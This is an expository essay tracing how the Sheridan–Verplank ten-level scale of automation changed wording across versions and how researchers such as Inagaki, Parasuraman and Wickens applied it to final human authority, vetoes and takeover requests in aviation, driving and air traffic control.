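| Notification, always | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Notification, on request | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Notification, at the computer's discretion | 9 and 10 | 9 | None | None |
| Computer ignores the human | None | 10 | 9 | 8 |

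If the inference is right, the computer needs the operator's approval to act at level 5 of the longer lists, but at level 5 of the eight-level list it acts unless the operator vetoes. While the operator is distracted by a fouled cable, the arm would therefore stay still under the longer lists and go ahead under the eight-level one.

PetroWiki's list also has eight levels, but it can't substitute for Sheridan's. PetroWiki calls it a revised version of the Sheridan and Verplank scale without crediting the revision to Sheridan, and its first two levels are closer to those in the 1978 scale than to any he published in 1992 or 2014.

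### Simplification or second thoughts

Inagaki called the 1992 list a simplified version, which seems right for most of it. Dropping the human column, the arrows and the requests made a three-page table short enough to fit on a slide. *Some remarks on human factors in driving automation*, a presentation built around Sheridan's answers to questions from Makoto Itoh of the University of Tsukuba, has a slide headed "Levels of Automation (Sheridan, 1992)".

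Narrowing the selection is the exception, because it adds a distinction that the longer table didn't have, so it looks more like an improvement than an abbreviation. The change at level 6 is harder to classify. It reverses the emphasis of the 1978 line, but Sheridan's worry in 2014 about whether controllers would have enough time suggests that he never decided ample warning was unnecessary. The simplest explanation is that he wanted a shorter phrase and picked one that omitted the ample warning, which was the important part.

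By 2014 Sheridan was using the scale as a teaching aid. It helps him make one point, that the long-debated question of whether pilots and controllers should stay "in the loop" has more than two possible answers. Nine short lines are enough for this, because the reader doesn't need to know who requests what. Sheridan adds that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were starting to appear at controllers' workstations.

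In his 2002 book, Sheridan takes a similarly relaxed view of another famous list, the one Fitts edited in 1951. According to the passages Inagaki quotes, he thought that using the Fitts list to allocate work would require data specific to each context, most of which didn't exist. He wanted to stop comparing people with machines but keep the facts about what each does best, as a reminder that they complement each other. He may well have seen his own scale in the same way. If so, he had little reason to protect its exact wording, and a line that lost its verb in copying would have mattered much less to him than to an engineer building a machine from it.

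## Approval, veto and notice: the dispute over final authority

An engineer building from the ten-level scale needs to know at which level the human loses final authority, meaning the last say on whether an action happens. In Inagaki's reading, the human has final authority up to level 5 and loses it at level 6.

Inagaki was examining the principle of human-centred automation, which he took from Charles Billings and David Woods. It requires a human to remain the final authority over the automation. If his boundary is right, the principle rules out the whole upper half of the scale, including the veto. He thinks this is too restrictive.

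### The boundary at level 5

In *自動化レベル* ("Levels of Automation"), a Japanese tutorial, Inagaki (2018) explains why the boundary falls between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5 the computer acts only when a human has explicitly told it to, whereas from level 6 it can do things that nobody asked for.

The naval defence system Aegis can operate with or without an operator's approval. In one mode, the computer handles the weapon delivery, but an operator has to press the fire button. In the fully automated mode, the system defends the ship without the operator, because an attack may leave too little time for a human to respond.

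Inagaki gives two arguments against requiring human authority. The first comes from William Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adapts to its user's workload, and is that people need an aid most when they have the least attention left to operate it. A pilot with time to instruct and monitor the computer could probably have managed without it.

The second argument, in Inagaki (2004), *Function Allocation between Humans and Machines*, is mathematical. Adding a constraint to an optimisation problem never improves the best solution, and "the human always decides" and "the computer always decides" are both constraints. This shows only that a designer who can give some decisions to the human and others to the computer will do at least as well as one who can't, provided the model of the situation is right. It leaves out the main attraction of a fixed rule, which is that everyone knows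 in advance who is in charge.

Inagaki also concedes that computers fail and receive bad data, so a human has the extra work of monitoring any computer that can act on its own. The experiments he reviews had mixed results. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the automation switched itself on, while Harris and colleagues found that tired people were less likely to switch it on when they should have.

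### Ten seconds and two seconds

"The last say" can mean that the computer acts only if the human approves, or that the human can veto an action before it happens. The human has both powers at level 5, only the veto at level 6, and neither at level 7. Inagaki's boundary depends on the first meaning.

His example of level 6 is the Airbus A350's response to a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The computer warns the pilots and starts a countdown of about ten seconds. If they neither cancel the warning nor switch to manual flight, it turns the aircraft off its route to avoid traffic below and begins an emergency descent. Pilots who think the sensor is wrong can cancel, and the computer can't overrule them. The only difference from level 5 is that they can't prevent the descent by doing nothing, which is what anyone would want if they had passed out. A veto with ample time seems to leave the human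 in charge, as long as the human is able to use it.

In *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005) tested 20 students in a driving simulator as they followed a car that sometimes braked hard. Without any alert, the students took 1.62 seconds on average to start braking. After several trials with correct alerts, the average fell to 1.29 seconds. When the alert then failed to come, it rose to 2.63 seconds.

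Two seconds is therefore enough for a practised foot movement in response to a familiar signal. A veto takes longer, because the driver has to work out whether the computer is wrong, and drivers who have learned to rely on the alerts have partly stopped watching the road. A driver with two seconds to veto an unfamiliar action has formal authority but too little time to use it. Inagaki's boundary is correct in this case, but because the window is too short rather than because the system is at level 6.

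He bases the boundary on the 1992 list. Under the 1978 wording, which provides for ample warning, a boundary between levels 6 and 7 would be at least as easy to defend.

A level 6 design can also be a compromise. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany although both carried the collision warning system. Inagaki (2005) recounts in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* that one crew descended as instructed, and the other also descended despite an instruction to climb. In the 2004 paper, Inagaki had suggested studying a version that flies the manoeuvre by default but lets pilots refuse when the instruction is clearly wrong. He wanted pilots to be able to refuse because the system can be wrong too, and an order to descend is dangerous if the aircraft is already low.

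### Level 6.5

Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray added level 6.5, between levels 6 and 7, for cases where there is no time for a veto. At this level the computer "executes automatically upon telling the human what it is going to do". In later work Inagaki dates the level to 1998, though in his 2005 papers he credits a 1997 symposium paper by the same three people.

Allowing time for a veto delays the action, but if the machine reports only afterwards, the human may not know why it is moving. Level 6.5 removes the veto but keeps the advance notice. Inagaki and colleagues write that the level is meant to carry out actions that safety requires in an emergency and to avoid "automation surprises", in which a machine's behaviour baffles its operator.

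Inagaki's standard example is ATS-P, a Japanese train protection system. When a train is going too fast to stop at a red signal, ATS-P sounds an alarm and applies the emergency brake at the same moment. By contrast, he puts one automatic braking system for cars at level 7, because its message appears only after the car has stopped.

He also puts the Boeing 777's thrust compensation at level 7, which is harder to justify. If one engine fails during takeoff, the system moves the rudder to keep the aircraft straight, and the rudder pedals move with it. The pilot feels the correction as it happens, so the pedal movement is closer to the train's alarm than to a report afterwards.

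The wording of level 6.5 also varies between papers. The 2005 papers use "upon telling", while the 2004 paper and Inagaki's *Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (2016) use "after telling". "Upon" means that the computer gives notice and acts at the same time. "After" would also cover a different design, in which the computer gives ten seconds' notice and then acts whatever the human says.

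People may not accept a computer that acts without letting them intervene. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) analysed how people rated their trust in automation that could take over decisions when time was short. When the automation allowed no intervention, people continued to trust it if it was completely reliable, but their trust tended to fall if it was highly but not perfectly reliable. Trust also fell when people disagreed with the automation, even if it was right. Real systems are never perfectly reliable, so designers should expect some loss of trust at level 6.5. Advance notice might reduce that loss, since the researchers concluded that operators' awareness of the situation matters for acceptance.

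#### The braking simulation

The 2005 paper also compares levels 4, 6 and 6.5 in a computer simulation. Two cars travel at 100 km/h, the second under adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance automatically but normally brakes at no more than 0.2*g*. The car in front then brakes at 0.4*g*. At level 4 the system only tells the driver to brake. At level 6 it warns the driver and brakes at 0.4*g* itself if the driver hasn't responded within two seconds. At level 6.5 it warns the driver and brakes immediately. The simulated drivers grow less vigilant as the trip goes on without incident, and in the worst state they don't respond at all.

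Each condition had 5,000 runs. With 80 metres between the cars, level 6 had no collisions. With 50 metres, the number of collisions depended on how far the driver's vigilance had declined, and in the worst condition all 5,000 runs ended in a collision. Level 6.5 had no collisions at either distance.

The result at 50 metres is less dramatic than it looks. From the simulation's own figures, if the driver never brakes and the system waits *w* seconds, the gap between the cars shrinks before both have stopped by

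*v*(2 + *w*)/2 − 0.05*g*(1 + *w*)²,

where *v* is the initial speed, 27.8 metres per second. With *w* = 2 this is about 51 metres, one more than the cars had. With *w* = 1.8 it is about 49 metres, and the car stops in time. A fifth of a second separates 5,000 collisions from none. Inagaki and colleagues doubt that shortening the window would help, because a driver may not be able to do anything useful in one second. That's a fair point about the driver, but the car would still have stopped.

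The simulation also couldn't show the disadvantage of losing a veto. The car ahead braked hard in every run, so there was never a reason to veto the automatic braking.

### Who should decide during takeoff

Inagaki's takeoff analysis does allow for false alarms, which makes it a better test of the principle. Suppose an engine-failure warning comes on while an aircraft is accelerating down the runway. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed called V1, but otherwise should take off and make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the warning, understand it, decide and start to slow down. A blown tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure.

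In the model, the pilot may judge the warning correct, judge it false, or hesitate. A "trustful" pilot who hesitates treats the engine as failed, and a "distrustful" one treats it as working. Mistakes can lead to an unnecessary stop, an unnecessary takeoff followed by an emergency landing, or a runway overrun. Inagaki compares the expected loss when the computer decides with the expected loss when each kind of pilot decides.

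| When the warning comes | Who can start to stop by V1 | Expected loss, lowest first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far below V1 | Pilot or computer | Distrustful pilot, trustful pilot, computer |
| Below V1 but near it | Computer, or a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the computer's place varies |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Distrustful pilot before trustful pilot; the computer's place varies |
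| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Computer, distrustful pilot, trustful pilot |

Ties are possible throughout the table. Its two ends make sense. At low speed, a pilot can catch some of the false warnings that a computer would act on. When it is too late for anyone to stop by V1, the right choice is to take off whether or not the engine has failed, but a pilot who believes the warning may try to stop anyway.

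One alternative to moving authority to the computer is a better display. Current cockpit displays show "engine failure" and leave the pilot to work out the correct response, which changes at V1. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, the model's losses in the last row would be equal for the pilot and the computer. Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a two-engine aircraft simulator. The new display helped people decide correctly, but some takeoffs still ended in overruns when humans had full authority, while none did when the computer could take over and continue the takeoff.

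This is probably the strongest evidence against a rule that the human must always decide, but it is equally strong evidence against giving the computer authority throughout, since the computer does worst at low speed. No single level suits the whole takeoff, because the best arrangement changes within seconds.

### Time against workload in a reactor

Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared approval, veto and notification in an emergency where a steam generator tube ruptures in a pressurised water nuclear reactor. The emergency procedure has seven steps, and they modelled a part in which someone has to shut off the coolant flow in one pipe. This involves sending a command to close a valve, operating the valve and checking its state.

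The researchers drew the work as a network of human and computer tasks at levels 5, 6 and 7, then simulated it many times, varying how reliable the human and the computer were. Inagaki reports that level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload.

Level 6 was faster than level 5, as expected, since the computer doesn't have to wait for a permission that may come late. It is less obvious why level 6 was also faster than level 7, which doesn't wait at all. Perhaps a human who sees the plan first can stop a mistake before anyone has to undo it, which saves more time than the waiting takes. At level 7 the human has less to do, which explains the lower workload, but can no longer check the plan first. The scale doesn't help a designer who has to choose between speed and lower workload.

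### One ground-collision system, two levels

Some combat aircraft carry an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which warns the pilot to pull up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't pull up hard, the system takes control and flies the recovery. *Adaptive Automation* puts this at level 6. Arakawa and Yakura (2022), in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication*, describe a system that likewise takes control if the pilot doesn't, and put it at level 7.

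Arakawa and Yakura use the scale from the 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. They credit that paper with putting the older ground proximity warning, which only tells the pilot to pull up, at level 4. The level 7 rating appears in their own comparison of the two systems, and they don't attribute it to the 2000 paper, so their article doesn't support citing that paper for level 7.

The two ratings differ because the system only partly matches either level's wording. Level 6 requires a veto. The pilot has some time to react, but can use it only to pull up before the system does. That isn't a veto, because the aircraft climbs either way and the pilot decides only who flies the climb. Inagaki treats acting first as equivalent to a veto, as he does in the braking simulation, where the driver has two seconds to brake, not to cancel the car's braking.

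If the pilot has no actual way to refuse the F-16's automatic recovery, the system moves up the scale, and level 6.5 is the closest fit because the notice comes with the action. Two chevrons on the display move towards each other as the danger grows. When they meet, a voice calls "Fly-up!" and the recovery begins at that instant. Level 7 is also reasonable, but it fits less well because it means a report afterwards, and this system warns first.

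Inagaki's own 2004 paper supports the same reading. It lists the system among those that take over when a critical event occurs, and puts the ones that do so immediately at level 6.5 or higher. The 2000 table has no level 6.5, so anyone using it has to choose between level 6, which requires a chance to veto that the system doesn't quite offer, and level 7, where the computer reports to the human only after acting, which is later than this system does.

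The rating also depends on whether it covers a whole sequence of actions or a single decision within it. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes such systems as warning the pilot, taking control, flying the aircraft out of danger and then returning control. The human is back in command at the end of that sequence, but the computer can have final authority over the decision to pull up.

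### Asking a driver to take over

A car's computer sometimes has to give control back to the driver. Inagaki found out how this can go wrong when he was testing cars on expressways around Tokyo. He was playing the part of a tense driver gripping the wheel, while a lane-keeping system did some of the steering. The car gave a spoken message that he didn't quite catch. At the next gentle curve it went straight across the lane boundary, because the computer had calculated from the forces on the steering wheel that he wasn't taking an active part and had handed the steering back to him.

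Inagaki and colleagues put that message at level 6, as an announcement that the car would hand over control in a few seconds. The computer's action here is its own withdrawal from driving. "You seem to be bored" would be level 4, and "Shall I let you drive yourself?" level 5. Telling the driver after the handover is level 7, and saying nothing is level 8 or higher. At level 6 the driver's silence counts as consent, so a driver who misses the message unknowingly consents to steer.

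The stakes are higher in conditional driving automation, in which the car does all of the driving under certain conditions but the person must take over on request. In slides from a March 2018 symposium, Inagaki (2018) points out that a car at 120 km/h travels 333 metres during a ten-second request. The slides also present an argument he made with Sheridan that year about how to word the request. Their baseline is the message "take over within *T* seconds". When the time runs out, the automation switches off whether or not anyone is driving. They compare this with messages based on levels 5, 6 and 6.5.

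Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over and *r* the probability that the driver refuses. A successful takeover has value *a*, and the car bringing itself to a safe state, for instance by stopping on the shoulder, has value *b*. The harm from a moving car that nobody controls is *c*. At level 6.5 the driver has almost no time, so the probability of a takeover falls to *p*′ and the value of a successful one falls to *a*′.

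| Request | If the driver does nothing | If the driver refuses | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 5: the automation switches off only once the driver is driving | The car makes itself safe | No separate refusal needed | *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* |
| Level 6: take over within *T* seconds, or refuse | Nobody controls the car after *T* | The car makes itself safe | *pa* + *rb* − (1 − *p* − *r*)*c* |
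| Baseline: take over within *T* seconds | Nobody controls the car after *T* | No way to refuse | *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c* |
| Level 6.5: take over now | Nobody controls the car almost at once | No way to refuse | *p*′*a*′ − (1 − *p*′)*c* |

Level 5 is best, followed by level 6, the baseline and level 6.5. Level 6 beats the baseline by *r*(*b* + *c*), the value of the veto. Level 5 beats level 6 by (1 − *p* − *r*)(*b* + *c*), the value of being safe when the driver doesn't answer.

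Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that conditional driving automation with the baseline request isn't a sensible goal. The best design, level 5, no longer fits the definition, because the car rather than the driver deals with a failed handover. They would either change the definition or add a category for such cars. They were criticizing the 2016 edition of the driving levels published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE replaced it in June 2018 with a revised edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

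The algebra is sound, but two of its assumptions may not hold. One is that *p* is the same for the first three requests. A driver who knows that the car will make itself safe might be slower to respond, which would reduce the advantage of level 5 if the driver would have handled the situation better than the car (*a* > *b*). The other is that the car can make itself safe. If it is handing over because its sensors have failed, *b* may be small or negative. Level 5 still has the advantage as long as a blind attempt to stop is better than no control, which seems likely but isn't certain.

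The baseline also has no clear place on the scale. It gives notice and time but no right to refuse, so it isn't level 6. If level 6.5 requires the notice and the action to come together, the baseline waits too long to qualify for that either. Two years earlier, Inagaki had put at level 6 a very similar message announcing that the automation would switch off in ten seconds. The 2018 comparison depends on distinguishing that kind of message from a real veto.

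The idea of final authority is also hard to apply to the level 5 request. A sleeping driver keeps final authority in Inagaki's sense, because the computer won't give up control without a human response, yet the computer goes on driving the car and chooses where to stop.

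## How the 2000 model of types and levels adopted the scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation does into four types and let each type have its own level. They used the ten-level scale for only one type, decision and action selection. A single level can't describe everything an automated system does. For example, when a car signals its driver to take over, its sensors have already detected the road and its computer has determined that the car can't handle what lies ahead, but the car may still have to choose a place to stop and steer there.

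Information acquisition means sensing and registering data, as a radar does. Information analysis means working something out from the data, such as where an aircraft will be in five minutes. Decision and action selection means choosing what to do, and action implementation means doing it. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one machine can combine very different levels. A radar display that predicts flight paths without giving advice automates much of acquisition and analysis, but no decisions or actions.

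A designer using the model picks a provisional level for each type and then evaluates it. The primary criteria are its effects on human performance: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If the designer finds a problem, they change the level and evaluate it again.

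Parasuraman and colleagues ranked the criteria this way because they thought automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A very reliable machine can still be badly designed if its operators lose the skills they will need when it fails. But the two sets of criteria are less separate than the ranking implies, because people become complacent about automation that nearly always works. A designer therefore can't judge complacency without knowing something about reliability.

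### The air traffic control panel

The model grew out of work for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had asked the National Research Council to study air traffic control and its possible automation. Wickens chaired the panel, and he and Parasuraman were among the editors of its second report, *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998). Growing traffic was creating pressure to automate, but the concern was that controllers would become too removed from the work to take over when equipment failed. The panel's central premise was that controllers must be able to do so, and even to take full manual control.

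In its first report, the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the panel had used the ten levels for automation in general. It guessed that most people would want an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, and a babysitting robot at level 1 or 2. In its 1998 report, the panel wrote that the scale "best represents the range of automation for decision and action selection", and added two scales, one for information and one for action, neither of which has ten levels.

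The panel listed six features of information automation: filtering data, sending each item to the people who need it, transforming raw data into something more useful, attaching an estimate of confidence, checking sensors against each other, and interpreting users' requests. For example, a computer could transform the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft into the time until they meet. The panel gave two slightly different rules for turning these features into a level. In the first chapter, the level depends on how advanced each feature is, but in the National Research Council's concluding recommendations, it depends only on which features are present. A system with crude versions of all six would therefore rate high under the second rule but not under the first.

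The action scale had two positions, manual and automatic, and the panel applied it only to the lower levels of the decision scale. At levels 2 to 4, a controller can carry out a suggested clearance (an instruction to an aircraft) by speaking it over the radio or by pressing a key that sends it as a data message. Higher levels have no manual option, because the computer executes the decision itself. In 2000 Parasuraman and colleagues turned the three scales into four types by splitting information automation into acquisition and analysis. They also replaced the two positions for action with a continuum.

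#### Information high, risky decisions low

The panel recommended high levels of automation for information. It considered controllers vulnerable when they must notice rare, unexpected events or project several flight paths into the future, and a computer can help with both. It also considered them very good at solving problems when accurate information stays in front of them.

For decisions, the level the panel recommended depended on uncertainty and risk. Handing an aircraft to another controller has predictable results, so the computer could do that at a high level of automation. A clearance is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For tasks like this, the panel wanted the computer to go no further than suggesting one option, which is level 4. It also advised that the controller carry out the suggestion by hand or voice, to encourage the controller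 to review it.

The panel allowed exceptions to the level 4 limit for designs that could prevent the loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork and still permit recovery from a failure. These conditions are demanding, and in practice they would have left most decisions that could endanger an aircraft with the controller.

The limit is also ambiguous in some cases, such as when the computer suggests a clearance and the controller sends it with one key. The panel treats this as level 4 with automatic implementation, but it also fits level 5, where the computer executes a suggestion once the human approves. The advice about hand or voice matters here because a controller who has to speak the clearance is at level 4 on either reading.

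The panel wrote that its scales were qualitative and not "dimensional, ordinal representations". This is hard to reconcile with a limit at level 4, which makes sense only if the levels have an order. The panel also implied an order when it described higher levels as leaving people progressively fewer choices. Perhaps it meant only that the distances between levels have no fixed size, which would be reasonable, but an ordinal scale doesn't require equal distances.

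### The 2000 table against the 1992 wording

The 2000 table closely follows the one the panel printed in 1998. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, transcribes the 2000 table with a few apparent slips, such as "approved" for "approves". Johnson and colleagues also reprint it, but add "The computer" to the start of every line that lacks it. The wording below comes from comparing these two copies with the 1998 table. The lines run from 10 down to 1, as they did in 2000.

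| Level | 2000 wording | Change from 1992 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (high) | "The computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human" | Lost "and" before "acts" |
| 9 | "informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to" | Lost "after execution"; gained "only" |
| 8 | "informs the human only if asked, or" | Lost "after execution" |
| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human, and" | Ended in "or" |
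| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution, or" | None |
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves, or" | None |
| 4 | "suggests one alternative" | Was "suggests one, and" |
| 3 | "narrows the selection down to a few, or" | None |
| 2 | "The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives, or" | Was "action alternatives, and" |
| 1 (low) | "The computer offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions" | Was "human must do it all" |

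The 2000 paper kept the numbers and the 1992 wording of the approval and veto levels. Sheridan was one of its three authors, but the paper did not restore the 1978 phrase that gave the human "plenty of time" to stop the computer.

The most damaging change is the loss of "after execution", the only sign in lines 8 and 9 that the computer had already acted. The panel dropped the phrase between the list in its 1997 report and the table in its 1998 report. Later copies carry over the omission, so their level 8 could describe a device that only gives a reading when someone presses a button.

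The panel credited the 1997 list to a 1987 work by Sheridan, although the list's wording is nearly identical to that in his 1992 book. If the credit is right, the one-column list is at least five years older than the book that people usually cite for it.

#### The order of printing

With level 10 at the top, the long sentence that links levels 2 to 9 appears in reverse order. Someone reading down the page meets "that suggestion" at level 5 before any suggestion has been mentioned, and doesn't reach "The computer", the subject for levels 3 to 9, until level 2.

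Even when read from the bottom up, the list no longer quite works as a sentence. Level 7 ends with "and", which joins it to level 8, so the computer necessarily informs the human and also informs the human only if asked. Read from the top down, the same "and" joins level 7 to level 6, so the computer executes the action and then allows time for a veto before execution. The "and" is probably a slip for the "or" in the earlier lists. It was already there in 1998, and Johnson and colleagues' copy still has it.

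The change from "and" to "or" at level 2 is an improvement because it makes levels 2, 3 and 4 alternatives. The airliner collision warning therefore fits level 4 without the loose reading that the 1992 list required.

The panel's table also had the labels "high" and "low", so some of the people Johnson and colleagues describe as adding them may only have copied them.

### Whether the ten lines fit the other three types

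Parasuraman and colleagues labelled their table as levels of automation for decision and action selection, and didn't offer it as a scale for the model's other three types of automation. Save (2014), in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, reports on a project to classify automation for SESAR, a European air traffic research programme. The project found that the ten-level scale needed significant adaptation to work for those three types.

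For a radar display, "suggests one alternative" could sensibly mean recommending one aircraft for the controller to look at. A veto is harder to interpret. The radar sweeps continuously, and nobody needs a chance to stop it from detecting the next aircraft. A veto over filtering would defeat the filter's purpose, because the controller would have to look at each aircraft the computer proposed to hide. Collecting information can have consequences of its own. A submarine's active sonar can give away its position, so a commander might well want a veto over each pulse, but that would be a veto over an action.

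Levels 7 to 9 treat informing the human as separate from the machine's task, but for a machine that gathers information, informing the human usually is the task. Even the panel's alarm clock has this problem, since ringing is both its action and its report. A level 10 sensor that gave people no information would be useless unless it sent its data to another machine.

Inagaki describes an alarm filter on airliners that fits awkwardly on the ten-level scale. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the filter may delay the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet, or until a certain time, such as 25 seconds, has passed since V1. A computer that decides whether to inform the human is at level 9, one level below full autonomy, but this filter follows a simple rule about when to ring a bell, and the pilots do all the flying.

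For information analysis, part of the scale may be in the wrong order. On the decision scale, a computer that reports only when asked is one level above a computer that always reports. Save compares tools that predict conflicts between aircraft. He places tools that work only when the controller asks, for instance to test a clearance before issuing it, at a lower level than tools that raise an alert by themselves. That seems right, because the controller still has to think of asking.

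Levels 2 to 4 can describe diagnosis well, as Inagaki's expert systems show, but he classes these systems under decision automation because they decide what is going on.

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) makes a similar reclassification of software that helps people explore data through interactive displays. It sorts systems by the ten levels and finds only five in use, the highest being the one at which the system acts and then informs the user. In one level 5 system, the user clicks "accept" before the computer merges or splits sets of documents. The wording of level 5 fits even though the task is analysis, because each change is a separate choice that someone can approve. The ten levels seem to apply wherever there is such a choice, including while gathering or analysing information.

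#### What the authors used instead

Parasuraman and colleagues described the other three types by what each does. Acquisition automation can move a sensor, rank or highlight incoming data, or, at a higher level, filter the data. Analysis automation can predict a future state or, at a higher level, combine several variables into one. The level of action automation depends on how much of the work the machine carries out.

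The 2000 model's example for action is a photocopier. In Inagaki's version, someone who needs five copies of a ten-page document can let the machine sort and staple them, let it sort but staple by hand, or do both by hand. The difference between these options doesn't involve suggestions or vetoes. Inagaki nevertheless gives the airliner collision warning level 4 for action as well as for decision, reasoning that it can't move the aircraft. Describing the action as "manual" would be clearer.

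These descriptions have no agreed numbers, so "high analysis automation" is less precise than "level 4". The SESAR project developed separate numbered scales from theory and 26 examples, with five levels each for acquisition and analysis, six for decisions and eight for actions, above a manual level 0. Level numbers aren't equivalent across scales. The collision warning is at decision level 4 on both the SESAR scale and the ten-level scale, but that level means low-level automatic decision-making in SESAR's terms and a suggestion in the 2000 table.

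The collision warning also shows that the 2000 table covers more than its title suggests. Airbus connected the warning to the autopilot, which can fly the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it, ready to disconnect the autopilot. On SESAR's scales, this raises the action level from 2 to 6 but leaves the decision level at 4. The ten-level scale is meant to rate decisions but can't separate them from actions. The system moves to level 6 or above on that scale because the computer now executes the manoeuvre without waiting for approval.

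At levels 5 to 9 the computer always carries out the action, so decision and action automation can't vary independently. For example, a machine at decision level 7 can't have manual action. The panel recognised this in 1998, when it offered a choice between manual and automatic action only at the lower levels, but a reader who sees four separate types in the 2000 model could easily miss it.

### A conflict aid, type by type

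Suppose an aid helps a controller keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically when their routes cross. Aircraft A is cruising at 35,000 feet. Aircraft B is at 24,000 feet, climbing at about 1,500 feet a minute, and will cross A's route in six minutes. The aid predicts that B will then be at 33,000 feet, 2,000 feet below A.

If B's climb rate could be wrong by *e* feet a minute, the predicted gap *G* could be wrong by *et* after *t* minutes. A cautious aid would raise an alert whenever

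*G* − *et* < 1,000.

With *e* = 200, the left side is 2,000 − 1,200 = 800 feet, so the aid raises an alert although the aircraft will probably pass safely. If the aid made the same calculation three minutes before the crossing, with the predicted gap unchanged, the result would be 1,400 feet and it would not raise an alert. Looking far ahead could produce a lot of false alerts in airspace with many climbing aircraft. This problem doesn't occur when both aircraft are in level flight.

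Applying the panel's advice and the model's criteria gives roughly these levels:

| Type | Level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information acquisition | High: the aid combines radar data and highlights A and B, but leaves other aircraft visible | Controllers can miss rare events, and a wrong highlight hides nothing |
| Information analysis | High where most aircraft fly level, with automatic alerts; lower where many climb or descend, with predictions on request | Projecting flight paths is hard for people, but frequent false alerts make the aid less useful |
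| Decision and action selection | Level 4 at most: the aid recommends stopping B's climb at 33,000 feet | B's pilot may be unable to comply, and a mistake could be very costly |
| Action implementation | Low: the controller speaks the clearance | Speaking it encourages the controller to check it |

Save's findings support a lower analysis level in complicated airspace. Validation reports on conflict-detection tools indicated that automatic alerts gave better support in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were changing height, tools that ran on request were the best compromise, because they still helped but produced fewer nuisance alerts. Reliability, a secondary criterion in the model, determines the level in this case.

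The decision level might also need to be lower than 4. Save describes two versions of a tool for sequencing arrivals. One gave the controller an exact speed for each aircraft and a time to begin its descent. The other showed only how much time the aircraft needed to gain or lose, such as six minutes or more. Controllers preferred the second version because local terrain and airspace restrictions often ruled out the ideal descent, and it let them choose another way to lose the time. With the first version, a controller who couldn't follow the instruction had to ignore the tool altogether. This was one airspace with unusual constraints, so it doesn't show that less specific advice is generally better.

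The looser advice doesn't clearly fit any of the ten levels because it doesn't list alternatives, narrow them down or suggest one. "Lose six minutes" sets a target and leaves the method to the human, which reverses the usual roles in supervisory control.

The same aid could also have a second decision level. Once B has passed A safely, the computer might automatically hand B to the next controller and then report the handoff. That would be level 7, and the panel's advice would allow it because the risk is low. The 1978 table's limit to a single decisive step is still useful here, because even with the aid divided into four types, one still has to say which decision a level describes.

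### What the model left open

Parasuraman and colleagues describe the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, but state that it does not prescribe what should be automated in a particular system. These claims are compatible if the model identifies what to consider and leaves the decision to the designer. "Objective" is still a strong word, because the model has no rule for weighing a lighter workload today against weaker skills in five years. Two careful designers could apply it to the same conflict aid and choose different levels. The panel's limit on risky decisions was much closer to a prescription.

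In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) revisits the origins of the idea of types and levels. The twenty years in his title go back to 1997, when the panel published its first report, so he seems to date the idea to the panel's work rather than the better-known 2000 paper. He calls the types "stages", which emphasises that information normally passes through them in order. He also defends a later version of the idea, in which stages and levels together make up a "degree of automation", and discusses ways to simplify or elaborate it.

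Slides from NASA reduce the four types to two: finding out what is going on and deciding what to do about it. They define a level by how much of the human's mental and physical work the automation replaces. Higher degrees of automation bring greater benefits when the machine works and greater problems when it fails. Defining levels by work replaced suits a radar or a photocopier much better than the ten-level scale does. But it separates approval from veto poorly, because a computer that needs approval before acting and one that acts unless vetoed may replace almost the same amount of work.

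## How the 2000 table displaced the report, and the errors that followed

Many authors credit Sheridan and Verplank with the ten levels but print the table from the 2000 paper. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) names the 1978 report as the origin of the scale, but its line for level 8, "The computer informs the human only if asked", lacks the words "after execution", which had dropped out by 1998. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) captions the table "Sheridan-Verplank levels" but cites the 2000 paper.

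Authors can arrive at this mismatch by following good practice. The 2000 paper acknowledged the earlier scale, as Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Look Who's Talking Now*. Someone who copies both the table and the acknowledgement ends up crediting the 2000 wording to Sheridan and Verplank. The table does descend from their 1978 scale, and scholars are supposed to credit whoever had an idea first, but the next reader can't see that the wording changed in between.

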